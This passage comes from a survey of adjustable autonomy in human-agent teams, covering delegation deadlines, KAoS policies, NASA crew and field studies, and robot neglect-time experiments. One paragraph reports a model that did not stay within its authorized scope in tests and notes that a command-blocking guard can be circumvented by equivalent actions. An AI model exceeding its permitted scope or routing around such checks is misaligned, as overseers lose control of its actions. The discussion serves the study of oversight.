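Here *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and *W*(*t*) is the loss from waiting until time *t*. *p*(*t*) is how likely a reply is at each moment, and *S*(*T*) is the chance that no reply has come by time *T*. The integral covers the cases where the human answers in time, and the last term covers those where the agent has to decide.

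Suppose the human's decision is worth 1.0 and the agent's is worth 0.6. Replies arrive at a constant rate of 0.2 per minute, so the average wait is five minutes, the same average that Scerri and colleagues give for users at their desks. Waiting *t* minutes subtracts 0.01*t*² from the decision's value, so each extra minute subtracts more than the one before.

At any moment, waiting a little longer has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is the chance of a reply, 0.2 per minute, times the improvement it would bring, 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. That comes to 0.08 per minute and never changes. The cost of waiting grows at a rate of 0.02*t* per minute, so it is nothing at first and passes 0.08 at four minutes:

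0.2 × 0.4 = 0.02*t*, so *t* = 4

Differentiating the formula for EU(*T*) gives the same condition. The agent should therefore ask, wait four minutes, and take over if the human has not answered. The human will answer within that time in about 55 per cent of cases. The next table compares this limit with others.

| When the agent takes over | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| At once, without asking | 0.60 |
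| After 4 minutes | 0.72 |
| After 5 minutes | 0.72 |
| After 10 minutes | 0.65 |
| Never | 0.50 |

Being a minute late hardly matters here. But if the agent waits forever for an answer, the result is worse than if it had never asked, even though the human decides much better than the agent.

The deadline depends on whom the agent is asking and what about. If the quality of its own decision were only 0.2, the agent should wait eight minutes. Friday's users took about an hour on average to answer a message on a handheld computer. At that rate, an agent with a decision quality of 0.6 should give up after only 20 seconds, because an answer is so unlikely to come while it is still useful. A fixed limit of five minutes would have been nearly ideal for users at their desks but far too long for users on the road.

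#### Steady costs give no deadline

The result changes if each minute of waiting adds the same penalty. If the penalty is 0.05*t*, each extra minute adds 0.05 but brings an expected benefit of 0.08, so the agent should keep waiting however long it has already waited. If the penalty is 0.10*t*, it exceeds the expected benefit from the start, so the agent should decide at once. At exactly 0.08 per minute, it makes no difference how long the agent waits.

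With a linear cost, the agent should therefore either always wait or never wait, so there is never a deadline. When the reply rate is constant, the time already spent waiting gives no information about how much longer the answer will take. If each minute also costs the same, the agent faces the same choice every minute and has no reason to decide differently. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if costs do not accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that has given control to a person should leave it there.

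In practice, an agent often has a reason to change its decision, such as a meeting about to start or a piece of debris getting closer. The reply rate may also fall, since someone who hasn't answered for an hour may have gone home. The lunar craft's 30-minute limit makes sense only if it reflects such a change, for example the time at which a small burn would no longer be enough.

#### Buying time

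Postponing moves back the clock used to calculate the cost of waiting. In the example with the quadratic cost, suppose that after four minutes the agent can postpone the meeting by four minutes. The cost of each further minute then starts again from zero, and the agent can expect to gain about another 0.12 by waiting for the human. Postponing is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

Four minutes after postponing a meeting, the agent faces the same choice, and if the penalty for postponing hasn't changed, it should postpone again. Such an agent can postpone the meeting 50 times. Attendees find a third delay more annoying than the first, so Scerri and colleagues made the penalty depend on the number of previous delays and effectively ruled out a fourth.

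### How the new version performed

Scerri and colleagues' system used a Markov decision process, a method for planning when the results of actions are uncertain. For each meeting, the software calculated in advance the best action in about 2,800 situations, which differed in things like the time, the user's location and whether the user had responded. Researchers in this field call the resulting list a "policy", but in KAoS, a policy is a limit on what an agent may do.

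Their model helps explain the early failures. For a small meeting with the user in the office, they estimated the value of acting alone at 14.8, of asking and waiting forever at −277, and of asking but eventually taking over at 41.9. Waiting forever scored so low because the penalty for waiting rose exponentially. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking was worth no more than acting alone.

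About ten people used the agents heavily from June to December 2000. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users about half of their meetings were delayed or cancelled. The agents usually moved at least half of the delayed meetings without the user's intervention. After the new method replaced the old one, the agents repeated none of the serious mistakes. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as handing control to the user a few minutes too early.

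The users were the research group that built the system, and the comparison is between an earlier and a later version, with no control group working without agents. But the agents ran day and night in a real office, where bad decisions inconvenienced people, so the result is more convincing than a staged demonstration. Some users disliked having their location posted on a web page, and some started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting.

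The researchers also generated random groups of 3 to 25 people and agents who could make a decision. In about 70 per cent of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When the harm from waiting grew slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When it grew quickly, it was usually best to ask briefly and then take over. Strategies with the most transfers were useful when the harm grew at a moderate rate.

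As the researchers raised the penalty for changing a meeting, Friday first asked its user more often and then less often. When the penalty was low, a mistake did little harm, so Friday could decide alone. It could also safely decide alone to leave a meeting unchanged when the penalty was very high. It needed advice mainly when the penalty was moderate. Horvitz's rule similarly has the agent ask in a middle range, but that range is one of probability.

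### Outside rules and the agent's own judgement

Outside enforcement helps most when the agent misjudges the quality of its own decisions. In the example of the four-minute deadline, suppose the agent estimates that its decisions are worth 0.9 when they are worth 0.6. It calculates that a reply would add only 0.1 and takes over after one minute, which lowers the true expected utility from 0.72 to 0.66. If it estimates that it decides as well as the human, it never asks. An overconfident agent therefore consults people too little. A KAoS policy that requires approval would not depend on the agent's estimate of its own ability.

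However, a rule that requires approval does not account for the harm a delay can cause. The agents in the Elves could take into account whether the user was at a desk, how many people were waiting and how often the meeting had already moved. With policies alone, somebody would have to write a separate rule for each combination of these factors or accept a single crude limit like the original five minutes.

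The two approaches also assume different things about the agents. Bradshaw and colleagues say that earlier work by Pynadath and Tambe assumed similar agents that were motivated to cooperate. That was reasonable for a research group running copies of its own program. But a space station might have robots from several agencies and companies, and controllers could not count on all of them to calculate the team's interests the same way. KAoS needs only an adapter for each type of robot.

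Scerri and colleagues also came to use some firm rules. Their users could forbid certain actions or situations, and some told their agents never to move a meeting to lunchtime. Others required the agent to ask them in particular circumstances, because they knew they would always be there to answer. The planning software then looked for the best strategy that satisfied the rules, and avoided steps that might later leave it with only forbidden choices. A Guard that checks each command as it arrives can't plan ahead in this way. It can stop a robot at the laboratory door, but the robot may already have made a long trip for nothing if it didn't consult the policies before setting off.

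However, these rules were part of the agent's own planning, so a fault in the planner could defeat them. A spacecraft should probably use both methods. Outside policies would block the few actions that nobody could undo, and within those limits the agent would work out when to ask and how long to wait. Kaa has features of both methods. It is outside the agent, but it relies on its own estimates to lift a prohibition, so its designers need to decide which prohibitions it may never lift.

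### Approving, interrupting and asking in current agents

Many programming agents built on language models ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, and the user can approve each action or let the agent approve them automatically. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic (2026) analysed how people used its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent.

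Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. The two changes fit together because someone who lets the agent run without checking every command in advance has to step in when it goes wrong. In KAoS's terms, experienced users widened the permissions and moved from approving to monitoring.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it. That is encouraging, because a question is most likely to be worth the delay on harder tasks. But the figures come from the company that makes the agent, and a count of questions doesn't show whether the agent asked the right ones. An agent might ask which of two designs the user prefers and then delete a file without asking.

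An agent that asks often may still exceed its limits. *OpenAI Shelves New AI Model After Internal Safety Tests, WSJ Reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a September *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. A separate program can block such a model's commands as a Guard does, but a general-purpose computer offers many ways to do the same thing. Whoever writes a rule against deleting a file has to anticipate a script that overwrites it as well as the delete command.

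## Studies of crews at work and field trials with robots

Anyone who writes rules for an agent needs to know how the crew actually works. A robot that looks for pliers in the locker named in the procedure will not find them if the crew keeps them clipped to a wall. In the early 2000s, researchers at NASA Ames and IHMC studied how astronauts spent their days on the space station. Ames and Johnson Space Center also tested prototype agents and a robot in the desert with working geologists.

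### A language for simulating work

The Ames researchers recorded much of what they learned in Brahms, a programming language for simulating people at work. An ordinary task analysis lists the steps of a job and tends to leave out informal logistics, such as finding the tools or noticing that something needs doing. In *Human-Agent Teamwork and Adjustable Autonomy in Practice*, Sierhuis, Bradshaw and colleagues compare this omission with medical expert systems, which reason about an illness but do not model how a doctor examines the patient.

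A Brahms model consists of agents, each with a location. Agents inherit activities from the groups they belong to, so eating breakfast can be programmed once for the station's crew group instead of separately for each astronaut. Agents also have beliefs, which may differ from the facts of the simulated world. When an agent's beliefs match the conditions of a rule called a *workframe*, the agent moves, communicates or does some other work, which can change both the facts and its beliefs. Rules called *thoughtframes* produce new beliefs from old ones without any action.

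Suppose a simulated astronaut has to replace a filter and believes the pliers are in a box in the laboratory, but a crewmate has left them in another module. One workframe sends her to the box. When she doesn't find them there, her belief changes, and another workframe sends her to ask the crewmate. If the search, the trip and the conversation add ten minutes, a 30-minute job takes 40. The delay doesn't have to be programmed, because it follows from where the pliers were and where she believed they were.

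Brahms represents what people do and in what order, including activities such as eating lunch, but leaves out most of the detail of how they think. It is therefore a reasonable tool for working out whether a robot will be in someone's way at a given time, but a poor one for predicting how a person will solve a new problem. Programmers can also run a Brahms model live, with real people and machines replacing some of the simulated ones, as NASA later did in mission control.

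### A day aboard the station

Acquisti, Sierhuis and colleagues, in *Agent Based Modeling of Collaboration and Work Practices*, used Brahms to simulate a day in the life of the station's crew, which then had three members. Because they could not go aboard to watch, they read manuals, procedures, flight rules, daily plans, ship's logs and crew debriefings, and relied particularly on videos that the crews had made. They checked their interpretation in interviews with astronauts, trainers and flight controllers.

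About 30 months before launch, planners set the objectives and resources for a crew's stay, and 18 months before launch they began on the main activities and the written procedures. During the stay, the crew received a detailed timetable for each day. The plan had to satisfy so many constraints on power, cooling, communications and crew time that a NASA training manual gave the main planning rule as "Thou shalt not replan". If the crew could not do a task in its allotted slot, they would skip it, and planners would try to fit it in at a later date. The exceptions were failures too serious to leave and the "job jar", a list of tasks for whenever somebody had time.

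The researchers modelled 7 May 2001, partly because they had a lot of data about that day, and then generalised the model so it could simulate other days. The commander was scheduled to replace a part of the toilet from 9:50 to 10:20, maintain life-support equipment until 11:00, and inspect a window of the Soyuz spacecraft until 11:30, when the crew had a call with the ground. The plan left no time between these jobs to put tools away or travel to the next one. If each of the first two had run ten minutes over, he would have had ten minutes left for the half-hour inspection, and under the rule he should have dropped it.

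Acquisti and colleagues found frequent differences between the plans and the logs. Some came from jobs that took longer than expected, although the second crew reported that the estimates had become much better since the first crew's stay. The researchers were more interested in the things crews did differently on purpose:

| What the plan assumed | What crews did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the procedure in an emergency | Relied on training and memory | Procedures were unclear or hard to get at |
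| Talk between modules over the audio system | Went to the other module to talk | Noise on the system |
| Do medical tests at the scheduled time | Did them in the morning | Personal preference |
| Upload medical data after each session | Uploaded it rarely | Shared equipment was not always free |
| Read the procedure | Read it on a laptop or printed it | Personal habit |
| Use the tools named in the procedure | Spent time looking for them | The inventory was not always right |
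| Use the barcode reader for inventory | Rarely used it | The inventory was not always right |

These have consequences that a timetable leaves out, although most of them look trivial. An astronaut who prefers a printed procedure has to go to the printer and may have to load paper first. Someone who crosses two modules to ask a question interrupts a crewmate's work as well as their own.

Crews also reordered, dropped and added tasks, sometimes without consulting the ground. The station's timetable set who did what and when, which came close to fixed-mode control, but in practice the astronauts kept some room to negotiate. A robot that followed the timetable exactly would have been in the wrong place when the crew departed from it.

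The logs, debriefings and interviews are better evidence about the crews than the simulation is. The researchers built the astronauts' habit of going to talk face to face into the model, so the simulated trips do not confirm that the habit exists. The simulation adds estimates of knock-on effects, such as how late the next job starts. Acquisti and colleagues give no figures for how closely its timings matched the real day, which would have been the obvious test. They do acknowledge that it can't reproduce the way real crews routinely improvise solutions to unexpected problems without help from the ground.

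### Small jobs for a flying robot

A robot could help fill these gaps without being able to run the station. It could find a missing pair of pliers, hold a light while someone works behind a panel, or bring up the next page of a procedure. Sierhuis and colleagues wanted robots to take over mundane or tedious work because the crew was spending much more time than planned on maintenance, which left less time for research.

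The Personal Satellite Assistant was the robot they had in mind, and the model for the cabin robot in the earlier examples. It was to be about the size of a softball, with fans to move it around the cabin and sensors for gas, temperature and fire. Bradshaw, Sierhuis and colleagues describe an ambitious day for it in *Human-Centered Design for the Personal Satellite Assistant*. The robot wakes an astronaut, briefs her over breakfast, and checks that the supplies for her first task are in stock. While she works, it shows her procedures and updates the inventory as she uses supplies. Later, a scientist on Earth steers a second robot around her experiment to get a better view. In the evening, a pair of robots feeds the laboratory specimens.

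Much of this would address problems that the station study found. For example, if the robot updated the inventory as the astronaut worked, nobody would have to pick up the barcode reader. But the designers expected hands-free operation to be the only way to interact with the robot, which made speech recognition essential. On the station, people crossed modules to talk because they couldn't hear each other well over the audio system. The robot might have understood speech at close range, as people did, but calling it from the next module could have been as frustrating as calling a crewmate.

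The designers wanted to be able to adjust the robot along every practical axis described earlier except the one about interrupting people. For instance, the robot could refuse if an astronaut was about to steer it into a wall.

Bradshaw and colleagues also wanted the robot to be a proper teammate, using a theory of *joint intentions*. Under this theory, team members commit themselves to a shared goal, and that commitment creates duties to one another. For example, a robot that can no longer carry the specimens' food has to tell the others, so nobody needs to write a separate rule for each possible failure, such as a flat battery or a jammed fan. In its general form, however, the theory requires more computation than any practical robot can do. They planned to use Brahms models of real work to decide which parts of the theory the robot could do without.

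The team's prototype was much simpler. It floated on a cushion of air above a table, where it could control which way it faced and move from one point to another. The team also had a software simulation, an early test of speech commands and a small Brahms experiment. A later paper, *Adjustable Autonomy and Teamwork for the Personal Satellite Assistant*, lists the same items. The table let the robot slide and turn with little friction, but only on a flat surface, so it didn't test whether the robot could hold its position in a cabin with people and air currents on every side. The breakfast briefing, the inventory updates and the robots working in pairs still existed only in the scenario. Astrobee, a later NASA robot for similar work, did reach the station.

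### Geologists, a robot and a wireless network

The Mobile Agents project got much further from the laboratory. During the Apollo landings, an astronaut in Houston known as the CapCom spoke to the crew on the Moon, tracked their time and position, and warned them when they were running late. Nobody on Earth could do this for a crew on Mars because of the communication delay. A crew member in the Martian habitat, whom the researchers called the HabCom, could take over, but would have trouble watching every moment of an excursion lasting four to seven hours. The project therefore set out to give part of the job to software.

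The astronauts, the HabCom and the robot each had a "personal agent", a Brahms program on a nearby computer. The astronauts carried their computers in backpacks and talked to their agents through headsets. They could ask an agent to record their position every minute, attach a spoken note to a bag of rocks, report how much time was left before the next activity, or pass a command to the robot. KAoS connected the agents over a wireless network.

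After preliminary tests in 2002 at Johnson Space Center and at Meteor Crater in Arizona, the team took the system to the Mars Society's Desert Research Station in Utah. More than 20 scientists and engineers spent two weeks there in April 2003, with two geologists playing the astronauts. Clancey, Sierhuis and colleagues (2004), in *The Mobile Agents Integrated Field Test*, report what went wrong almost day by day:

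| Working day | Test | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wired test in the habitat | Heat burned out a power regulator, and the speech software misinterpreted commands |
| 4 | Wireless test in the habitat | Alarms and emails slowed the system down |
| 5 | Test on the porch, then a walk indoors | Many bugs and some unfinished code |
| 6 | Walk around the habitat | GPS did not work indoors, and the health sensors could not start until the astronaut's headset and helmet were on |
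| 7 | The same walk with the robot | The team was still testing basic commands for the first time |
| 8 | Walk to a nearby dry wash | Radio signals bounced off the hills, and the network failed |
| 9 | The same kind of walk with the robot | The robot navigated unreliably |
| 11 | Excursion to Lith Canyon | The system coped with dropouts, but the terrain still limited it |

Changing and testing the models took nearly five of the 11 working days. The researchers had already cut three more distant excursions from the plan.

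The excursion to Lith Canyon, 5 kilometres from the habitat, was the most realistic test. Setting up the radio equipment took nearly two days, and the excursion lasted about an hour and a half. At the head of the canyon, the backpacks lost contact with the habitat, as the team had expected, and the software held messages until it could send them. The geologists refused to go over a metre-high drop, so they changed the plan and walked around it. The robot could not follow them into the canyon, and even along the ledge above, somebody had to stand near it and drive it by remote control.

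In the canyon, the two astronauts' agents sent 40 messages to store data but passed on only one command for the robot, a request for a photograph, which the robot did not carry out. The agents were useful for keeping records and tracking time, and the robot contributed almost nothing. Sierhuis and colleagues had described agents that would change their own level of autonomy according to where the crew was and how far behind schedule it had fallen. But the functions that Clancey and colleagues list for April 2003 are tracking, logging, timing and simple robot commands, so the trial provides very little evidence about adjustable autonomy.

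The field trial was more informative about the people. The HabCom had to listen to the astronauts' radio conversation, alerts from his own agent, and calls from support staff checking the equipment, and he frequently missed problems and requests. The two geologists worked in parallel without a shared voice channel and had to make an effort to avoid duplicating work.

The team also found out by trial and error how much the agents needed to say. By the end of the first week, an agent repeated each command as a question before acting, then reported when it had carried the command out. The confirmations showed that the software had understood, but an astronaut in a helmet had to speak twice to get one thing done. On a longer mission, the agents accumulated beliefs until their reasoning slowed down, and the programmers had to make them forget messages they had already dealt with.

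#### Later trials

The team returned in 2004 with a science database in the habitat and a group of remote scientists, who received the data after an artificial five-minute delay. *Automating CapCom Using Mobile Agents and Robotic Assistants* (Clancey, Sierhuis and colleagues, 2007) reports that the robot followed the geologists about 150 metres through a narrow, winding canyon, which it had not entered the year before. The geologists had it take photographs and wait at chosen spots to relay radio signals. At its speed of 0.15 metres a second, the 150 metres would have taken about 17 minutes without stops.

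The team lowered the robot into the canyon with a block and tackle. The system still needed a dozen support people and a small camp in the field, and excursions sometimes ended after dark with everyone too tired to continue the simulated mission indoors. One of the project's targets was 80 per cent less human monitoring than Apollo had needed. The trial can't show that the software had begun to save anyone time, although a dozen helpers for two geologists may be normal for a prototype.

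In April 2005, eighteen scientists and engineers spent another two weeks in Utah (Clancey, Sierhuis and colleagues, *The Mobile Agents 2005 Field Test at MDRS*). TerraDaily reported that the team aimed to have robots take the initiative and work together to help astronauts, a much harder goal than obeying spoken commands. In September 2006, the project joined a larger NASA exercise near Meteor Crater. *Mobile Agents Integrate Astronauts, Rover, and Mission Support in Desert-RATS Mission Simulation* (Clancey, Sierhuis and colleagues, 2007) describes how test subjects there wore pressurised spacesuits and used a prototype rover, with support from a team in Houston. Suits matter because they restrict movement and hearing. The team had left them out in Utah in 2003 to concentrate on making the network and software work.

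### Agents that help repair a plan

Bradshaw, Acquisti and colleagues report in *Teamwork-Centered Autonomy for Extended Human-Agent Interaction in Space Applications* that communication broke down frequently during the field tests and that the Mobile Agents software had no model of teamwork. An agent could process only one request at a time and could not connect several requests that served the same goal.

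One geologist might ask the robot to photograph a cliff while the other needs it to stay at a bend in the canyon and relay the radio signal. A human assistant would see the conflict, decide which job mattered more and tell one of the geologists to wait, but the agents could not do any of this.

In 2004, Bradshaw and colleagues proposed correcting these weaknesses with an approach they called *teamwork-centred autonomy*. A conventional planning program produces a complete plan from a set of goals as efficiently as it can. They argued that when people work alongside the program, any plan is provisional, because somebody may object, find a better way or be late. The software should therefore be able to share part of a plan, accept a change and revise the rest. They did not think a designer could add these abilities later by giving a friendlier interface to a program built to work alone.

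The programme combined Brahms models of how people work with KAoS policies on how agents should behave towards them. It added a program called the Collaboration Management Agent, which keeps track of the overall plan and helps repair it. Bradshaw and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that cannot plan and comes up against an obstacle. On the Moon, it might go like this:

1. A rover reaches a boulder it can't get around. It reports the problem and waits.
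2. The Collaboration Management Agent looks for a solution. If it can't find a suitable one, it contacts a person.
3. The person suggests a longer route. The program warns that this would take the rover out of radio range, so they choose another.
4. The program works out who else the new route affects, such as a second robot that was expecting the rover's help at noon.
5. The second robot has already done half its work under the old plan. The program negotiates again until everyone has tasks that fit together, and only then does the new plan start.

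The last two steps are easy to overlook. Getting one rover around a boulder is fairly simple, but a change that works for that rover can leave another robot waiting for help that won't arrive.

Bradshaw and colleagues made the program optional, so that agents could carry on without it if it failed or was out of range. This keeps one computer from stopping a whole team. But it also means that agents must do without the program during some of the breakdowns that the field tests had shown to be common. A rover in a radio shadow is quite likely to need a new plan, and it would have to rely on whatever planning ability it had on board.

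The researchers also hoped to spare astronauts the details of writing policies. An astronaut might tell a robot to stay away from a ledge, as if giving advice, and KAoS would turn the remark into a policy. This would be far quicker than picking an actor and an action from menus, but the software would have to work out details the astronaut had not mentioned, such as whether the rule applied to other robots or still applied the next day.

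#### What the programme planned to measure

The paper presents the programme's evaluations as future work and reports no results from them. Bradshaw and colleagues planned to test whether KAoS kept agents safe and effective when software failed or circumstances changed. They also planned to compare what people expected an agent to do with what it did, and to measure how quickly an authorised person could stop it. In the laboratory, they planned to give operators a second task alongside the main one. If performance on the main task fell sharply as the extra load grew, the agent was probably taking up too much of their attention. They intended to use the laboratory results in the field trials, and to compare the benefits and drawbacks of mixed teams with those of people or robots alone.

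The researchers wrote that a good system takes little of a person's time at each interaction and maximises neglect time, the period between interactions. This standard fits rather awkwardly with the rest of their programme, because they had designed the Collaboration Management Agent to ask for help and discuss alternatives, which takes time. An agent that broke the team's plan without consulting anyone could score better on neglect time than one that stopped to resolve the problem. Neglect time therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of how well the whole team did.

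### Robots that ask for help

In NASA's Peer-to-Peer Human-Robot Interaction project, which Terrence Fong led at Ames in the mid-2000s, a robot that was unsure could ask a person a question during the work rather than stopping until an operator noticed. The project tried this with a team of people and robots on a simulated lunar construction job, in which robots worked on the seams between panels and inspected them. The researchers examined how people's interventions affected the team's performance.

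Interventions are worth studying because they take people's time, but a low number is not always good. For example, a robot might ask whether a seam looks sound, and a person might spot a crack in it. If the robot had guessed instead, the team would have recorded one fewer intervention but might have had to repair a leaking habitat.

The arrangement also differs from Mobile Agents, where a geologist usually started the exchange with a command. When a robot can start it, the person has to be free to answer. On a building site with two people and several robots, questions could easily arrive faster than anyone could handle them, much as alerts did for the HabCom in Utah.

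### Why the field cannot isolate one dimension

Observation and field trials are good at revealing problems that nobody thought to test for. A laboratory experiment on speech recognition would not have shown that astronauts prefer to float to the next module, nor would a computer model have shown that geologists would refuse a particular drop. One trial can be enough if the failure is clear. After Lith Canyon, Clancey and colleagues knew they needed a robot that could handle the ground geologists like to explore.

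It is hard to tell from a trial whether a team worked better because an agent had more freedom or more ability. The robot got stuck on a ledge in 2003 but followed geologists through a canyon in 2004. By then, the team had changed the software, the route and the radio network, gained a year of experience, and lowered the robot past the worst of the terrain. Any of these could account for some of the improvement.

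In the field, a single event can also change both dimensions of autonomy. When a robot goes behind a cliff and loses its radio link, it becomes less self-sufficient because it can no longer use the computers or people at the other end. It also becomes temporarily more self-directed, because nobody can tell it to stop. If it then does the job badly, researchers can't tell from the trial whether it had too little help or too much freedom.

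To measure the effect of letting the robot choose its own route, for example, a researcher would have to run the excursion many times with and without that permission, keeping everything else the same. Twenty runs each way, at one a day, would take eight working weeks, with a dozen support staff in the desert throughout. By the end, the geologists would know the canyon so well that the robot's choice of route would hardly matter to them.

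## Laboratory comparisons of fixed, adjustable and mixed-initiative control

In a laboratory, researchers can repeat a task many times and vary who controls the robot while keeping the route and equipment the same. Two American groups did this in the early and mid-2000s. Researchers at Brigham Young University measured how a robot's performance declined while its operator was busy with something else, and a group at Carnegie Mellon University compared several ways for one person to share control of three assembly robots.

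### How many robots can one person serve?

An operator can look after one robot while another runs unattended. The number of robots one person can manage this way depends on neglect time and interaction time. Bradshaw and colleagues used neglect time to mean the period between interactions, which is easy to record but would make a robot stuck against a wall look as if it needed no help. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time more strictly, as how long an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend to bring the robot back to its best performance.

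For identical robots that work independently, the most that one person can serve is

(neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose an operator can leave each robot alone for 60 seconds and needs 20 seconds to give it new instructions. The operator can handle at most (60 + 20) / 20, or four, robots, because after instructing one there is just enough time to instruct three others before the first needs attention again.

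But the operator also has to find out what each robot has been doing. If that takes another 20 seconds, each interaction lasts 40 seconds, and the limit drops to 100 / 40, or 2.5. Two robots would leave the operator a little spare time, and a third would spend part of its time waiting.

Olsen and Goodrich call this number the fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They warn that a designer can increase neglect time just by slowing the robot down. At half speed, the robot in the example would take twice as long to reach the next turning, so its neglect time would rise to 120 seconds and the fan-out to seven. But seven robots at half speed cover less ground than four at full speed.

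There are other reasons to treat the limit with caution. Each extra robot gives the operator more to remember, so interactions take longer as the team grows. Some tasks also don't have enough work for more robots, so a third robot adds nothing if there are only two targets to find. And an operator who doesn't trust a robot will check on it long before it needs help, which shortens the measured neglect time even if the robot is doing well.

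If the robots differ, each one must be able to wait while the operator serves all the others. Suppose three robots each need 20 seconds of attention, and one of them can wait only 30 seconds. Serving the other two takes 40 seconds, so one person cannot manage the team, however long those two can wait.

### Six criteria for a good team

Fan-out measures how far an operator can divide their attention, but it omits much that a space crew would care about. Bradshaw and colleagues planned tests for KAoS that covered six criteria. The examples in the table, about the cabin robot, are illustrative.

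| Criterion | What the tests would assess | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Whether the system stays effective after unforeseen hardware or software failures | The robot finishes its patrol after its camera fails |
| Safety | Whether it prevents certain kinds of dangerous actions or situations | The robot never closes a valve that sleeping crew members depend on |
| Predictability | How closely people's predictions match what the agent does | The crew can tell which module the robot will visit next |
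| Controllability | How quickly an authorised person can prevent, stop, enable or start an action | The robot stops at once when a crew member tells it to |
| Effectiveness | How closely the agent's behaviour matches what people wanted | The robot photographs the right panel |
| Adaptability | How well the agent responds to changes in context | The robot takes another route when a hatch is shut |

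An agent can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, a robot that always gets stuck at the same hatch is predictable but ineffective.

Experimenters have usually used a shorter list of measures. For example, *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes three experiments on indoor search and exploration with a mixed-initiative robot, which assessed workload, human error and overall performance. The Carnegie Mellon comparison measured speed, success and workload. None of these measures would show whether the operator could predict what the robots would do next.

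### From expected curves to measured ones

Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, built a system in which one person could control two small wheeled robots from a laptop. Besides a dormant mode, each robot had four modes, and the researchers sketched how they expected its effectiveness to fall in each one as the operator attended to it less:

| Mode | What the operator does | Expected effectiveness |
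|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | Steers with a joystick while the robot avoids obstacles | High, but drops almost at once under neglect |
| Waypoints | Puts waypoints and arrows on a map | Fairly high until the robot runs out of waypoints |
| Goal-biased autonomy | Marks regions to seek or avoid | Lower, with a slower decline |
| Full autonomy | Lets the robot wander and map its surroundings | Low but steady |

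These curves showed expected results, since the experiments in the paper's title had not yet been run. In one planned experiment, a person would steer a robot around the top floor of the researchers' building while repeatedly subtracting seven, starting from 3,653. Crandall and Goodrich's follow-up, also titled *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, presented the same curves, again without measurements.

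The reasoning behind the curves is useful for space work. Goodrich and colleagues treated neglect as a voluntary time delay. For the robot, an operator who turns away for 40 seconds is much like one whose signal takes 40 seconds to arrive. Methods that engineers developed for distant robots, such as waypoints, should therefore also help when the operator is nearby but busy.

Only the operator could change modes in this system, so the autonomy was adjustable but the choice of mode was not mixed-initiative. Within a mode, the robot had some control. In assisted teleoperation, it used the joystick input as a guide but steered away from obstacles, unless the operator persisted long enough to override it. Goodrich and colleagues also described an interface program that could change the mode by itself when the operator had too much to do.

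Crandall and colleagues eventually measured curves of this kind. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes. None had experience with the robots, and each used two of the three control schemes being compared. With teleoperation, students steered by joystick and the robot avoided obstacles. With point-to-point control, they told the robot what to do at the next junction. With scripted control, they gave it a series of waypoints.

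When a student finished with a robot, the software locked them out of it for a set time, during which they had to guide a second robot or do two-digit arithmetic. The researchers scored each robot by dividing the speed at which it approached its goal by its top speed of 30 inches per second, so a robot that got 15 inches closer each second scored 0.5.

In mazes of moderate complexity, teleoperated robots reached their best performance soonest after an operator began attending to them. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots following waypoints were still working at about 40 per cent of capacity, while the others had stopped or nearly stopped. The operator had to attend to a teleoperated robot almost constantly to maintain an average performance of even 0.3. The teleoperation curve is the least certain, because the researchers used only 15 of the 120 sessions for it and set a single neglect time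 of ten seconds.

The results were less clear-cut when eight experienced students drove a real robot around a condemned building full of boxes, with *Tetris* as the distraction. Point-to-point control now outperformed waypoints while the operator was attending, but its performance still deteriorated faster under neglect. Waypoints had lost some of their advantage because the robot could not locate itself exactly, so a point on the map did not always correspond to the right place on the floor.

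These experiments cannot separate the two dimensions of autonomy. A robot that follows waypoints can navigate on its own for longer, which makes it more self-sufficient, and it may also go longer without instructions, which makes it more self-directed. The controls also changed, from a joystick to a map. Crandall and colleagues deliberately treated autonomy and interface as a single package. This is reasonable for choosing between finished systems, but it does not show which part of the package made the difference.

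The schemes also stayed the same throughout each session, so the experiments compare fixed modes, but they do suggest when switching would be worthwhile. In the condemned building, an operator with nothing else to do would do better with point-to-point control, and one about to turn away would do better with waypoints. An adjustable robot could offer both, but being able to switch would help only if the operator's attention varied.

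#### Predicting how a team will do

Crandall and colleagues also tested whether measurements of individual robots could predict the performance of a team. They first measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people. Another 24 people then each managed three simulated robots, which had to reach nine goals. Some robots used point-to-point control, and others planned their own paths through a region that the operator picked.

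The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex ones, teams with two or three point-to-point robots finished much sooner than predicted. The formula assumes that robots work independently, but any robot could collect any goal. Overloaded operators parked their robots in different parts of the maze and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. Measuring a single robot would not reveal that people can reorganise the work in this way. The predictions still ranked the teams in almost the right order, which is what a designer would need to choose between them.

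### Building a frame with three robots

The Carnegie Mellon experiments address more directly the question of who may take control. Their long-term aim was for people on Earth to help robots assemble large structures in orbit, such as solar power arrays a kilometre wide. *Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Assembly by Coordinated Teams* (Brookshire, Singh and Simmons, 2004) describes an early version in which three robots docked both ends of a suspended beam. It compares teleoperation, full autonomy and "sliding autonomy", the group's term for adjustable autonomy.

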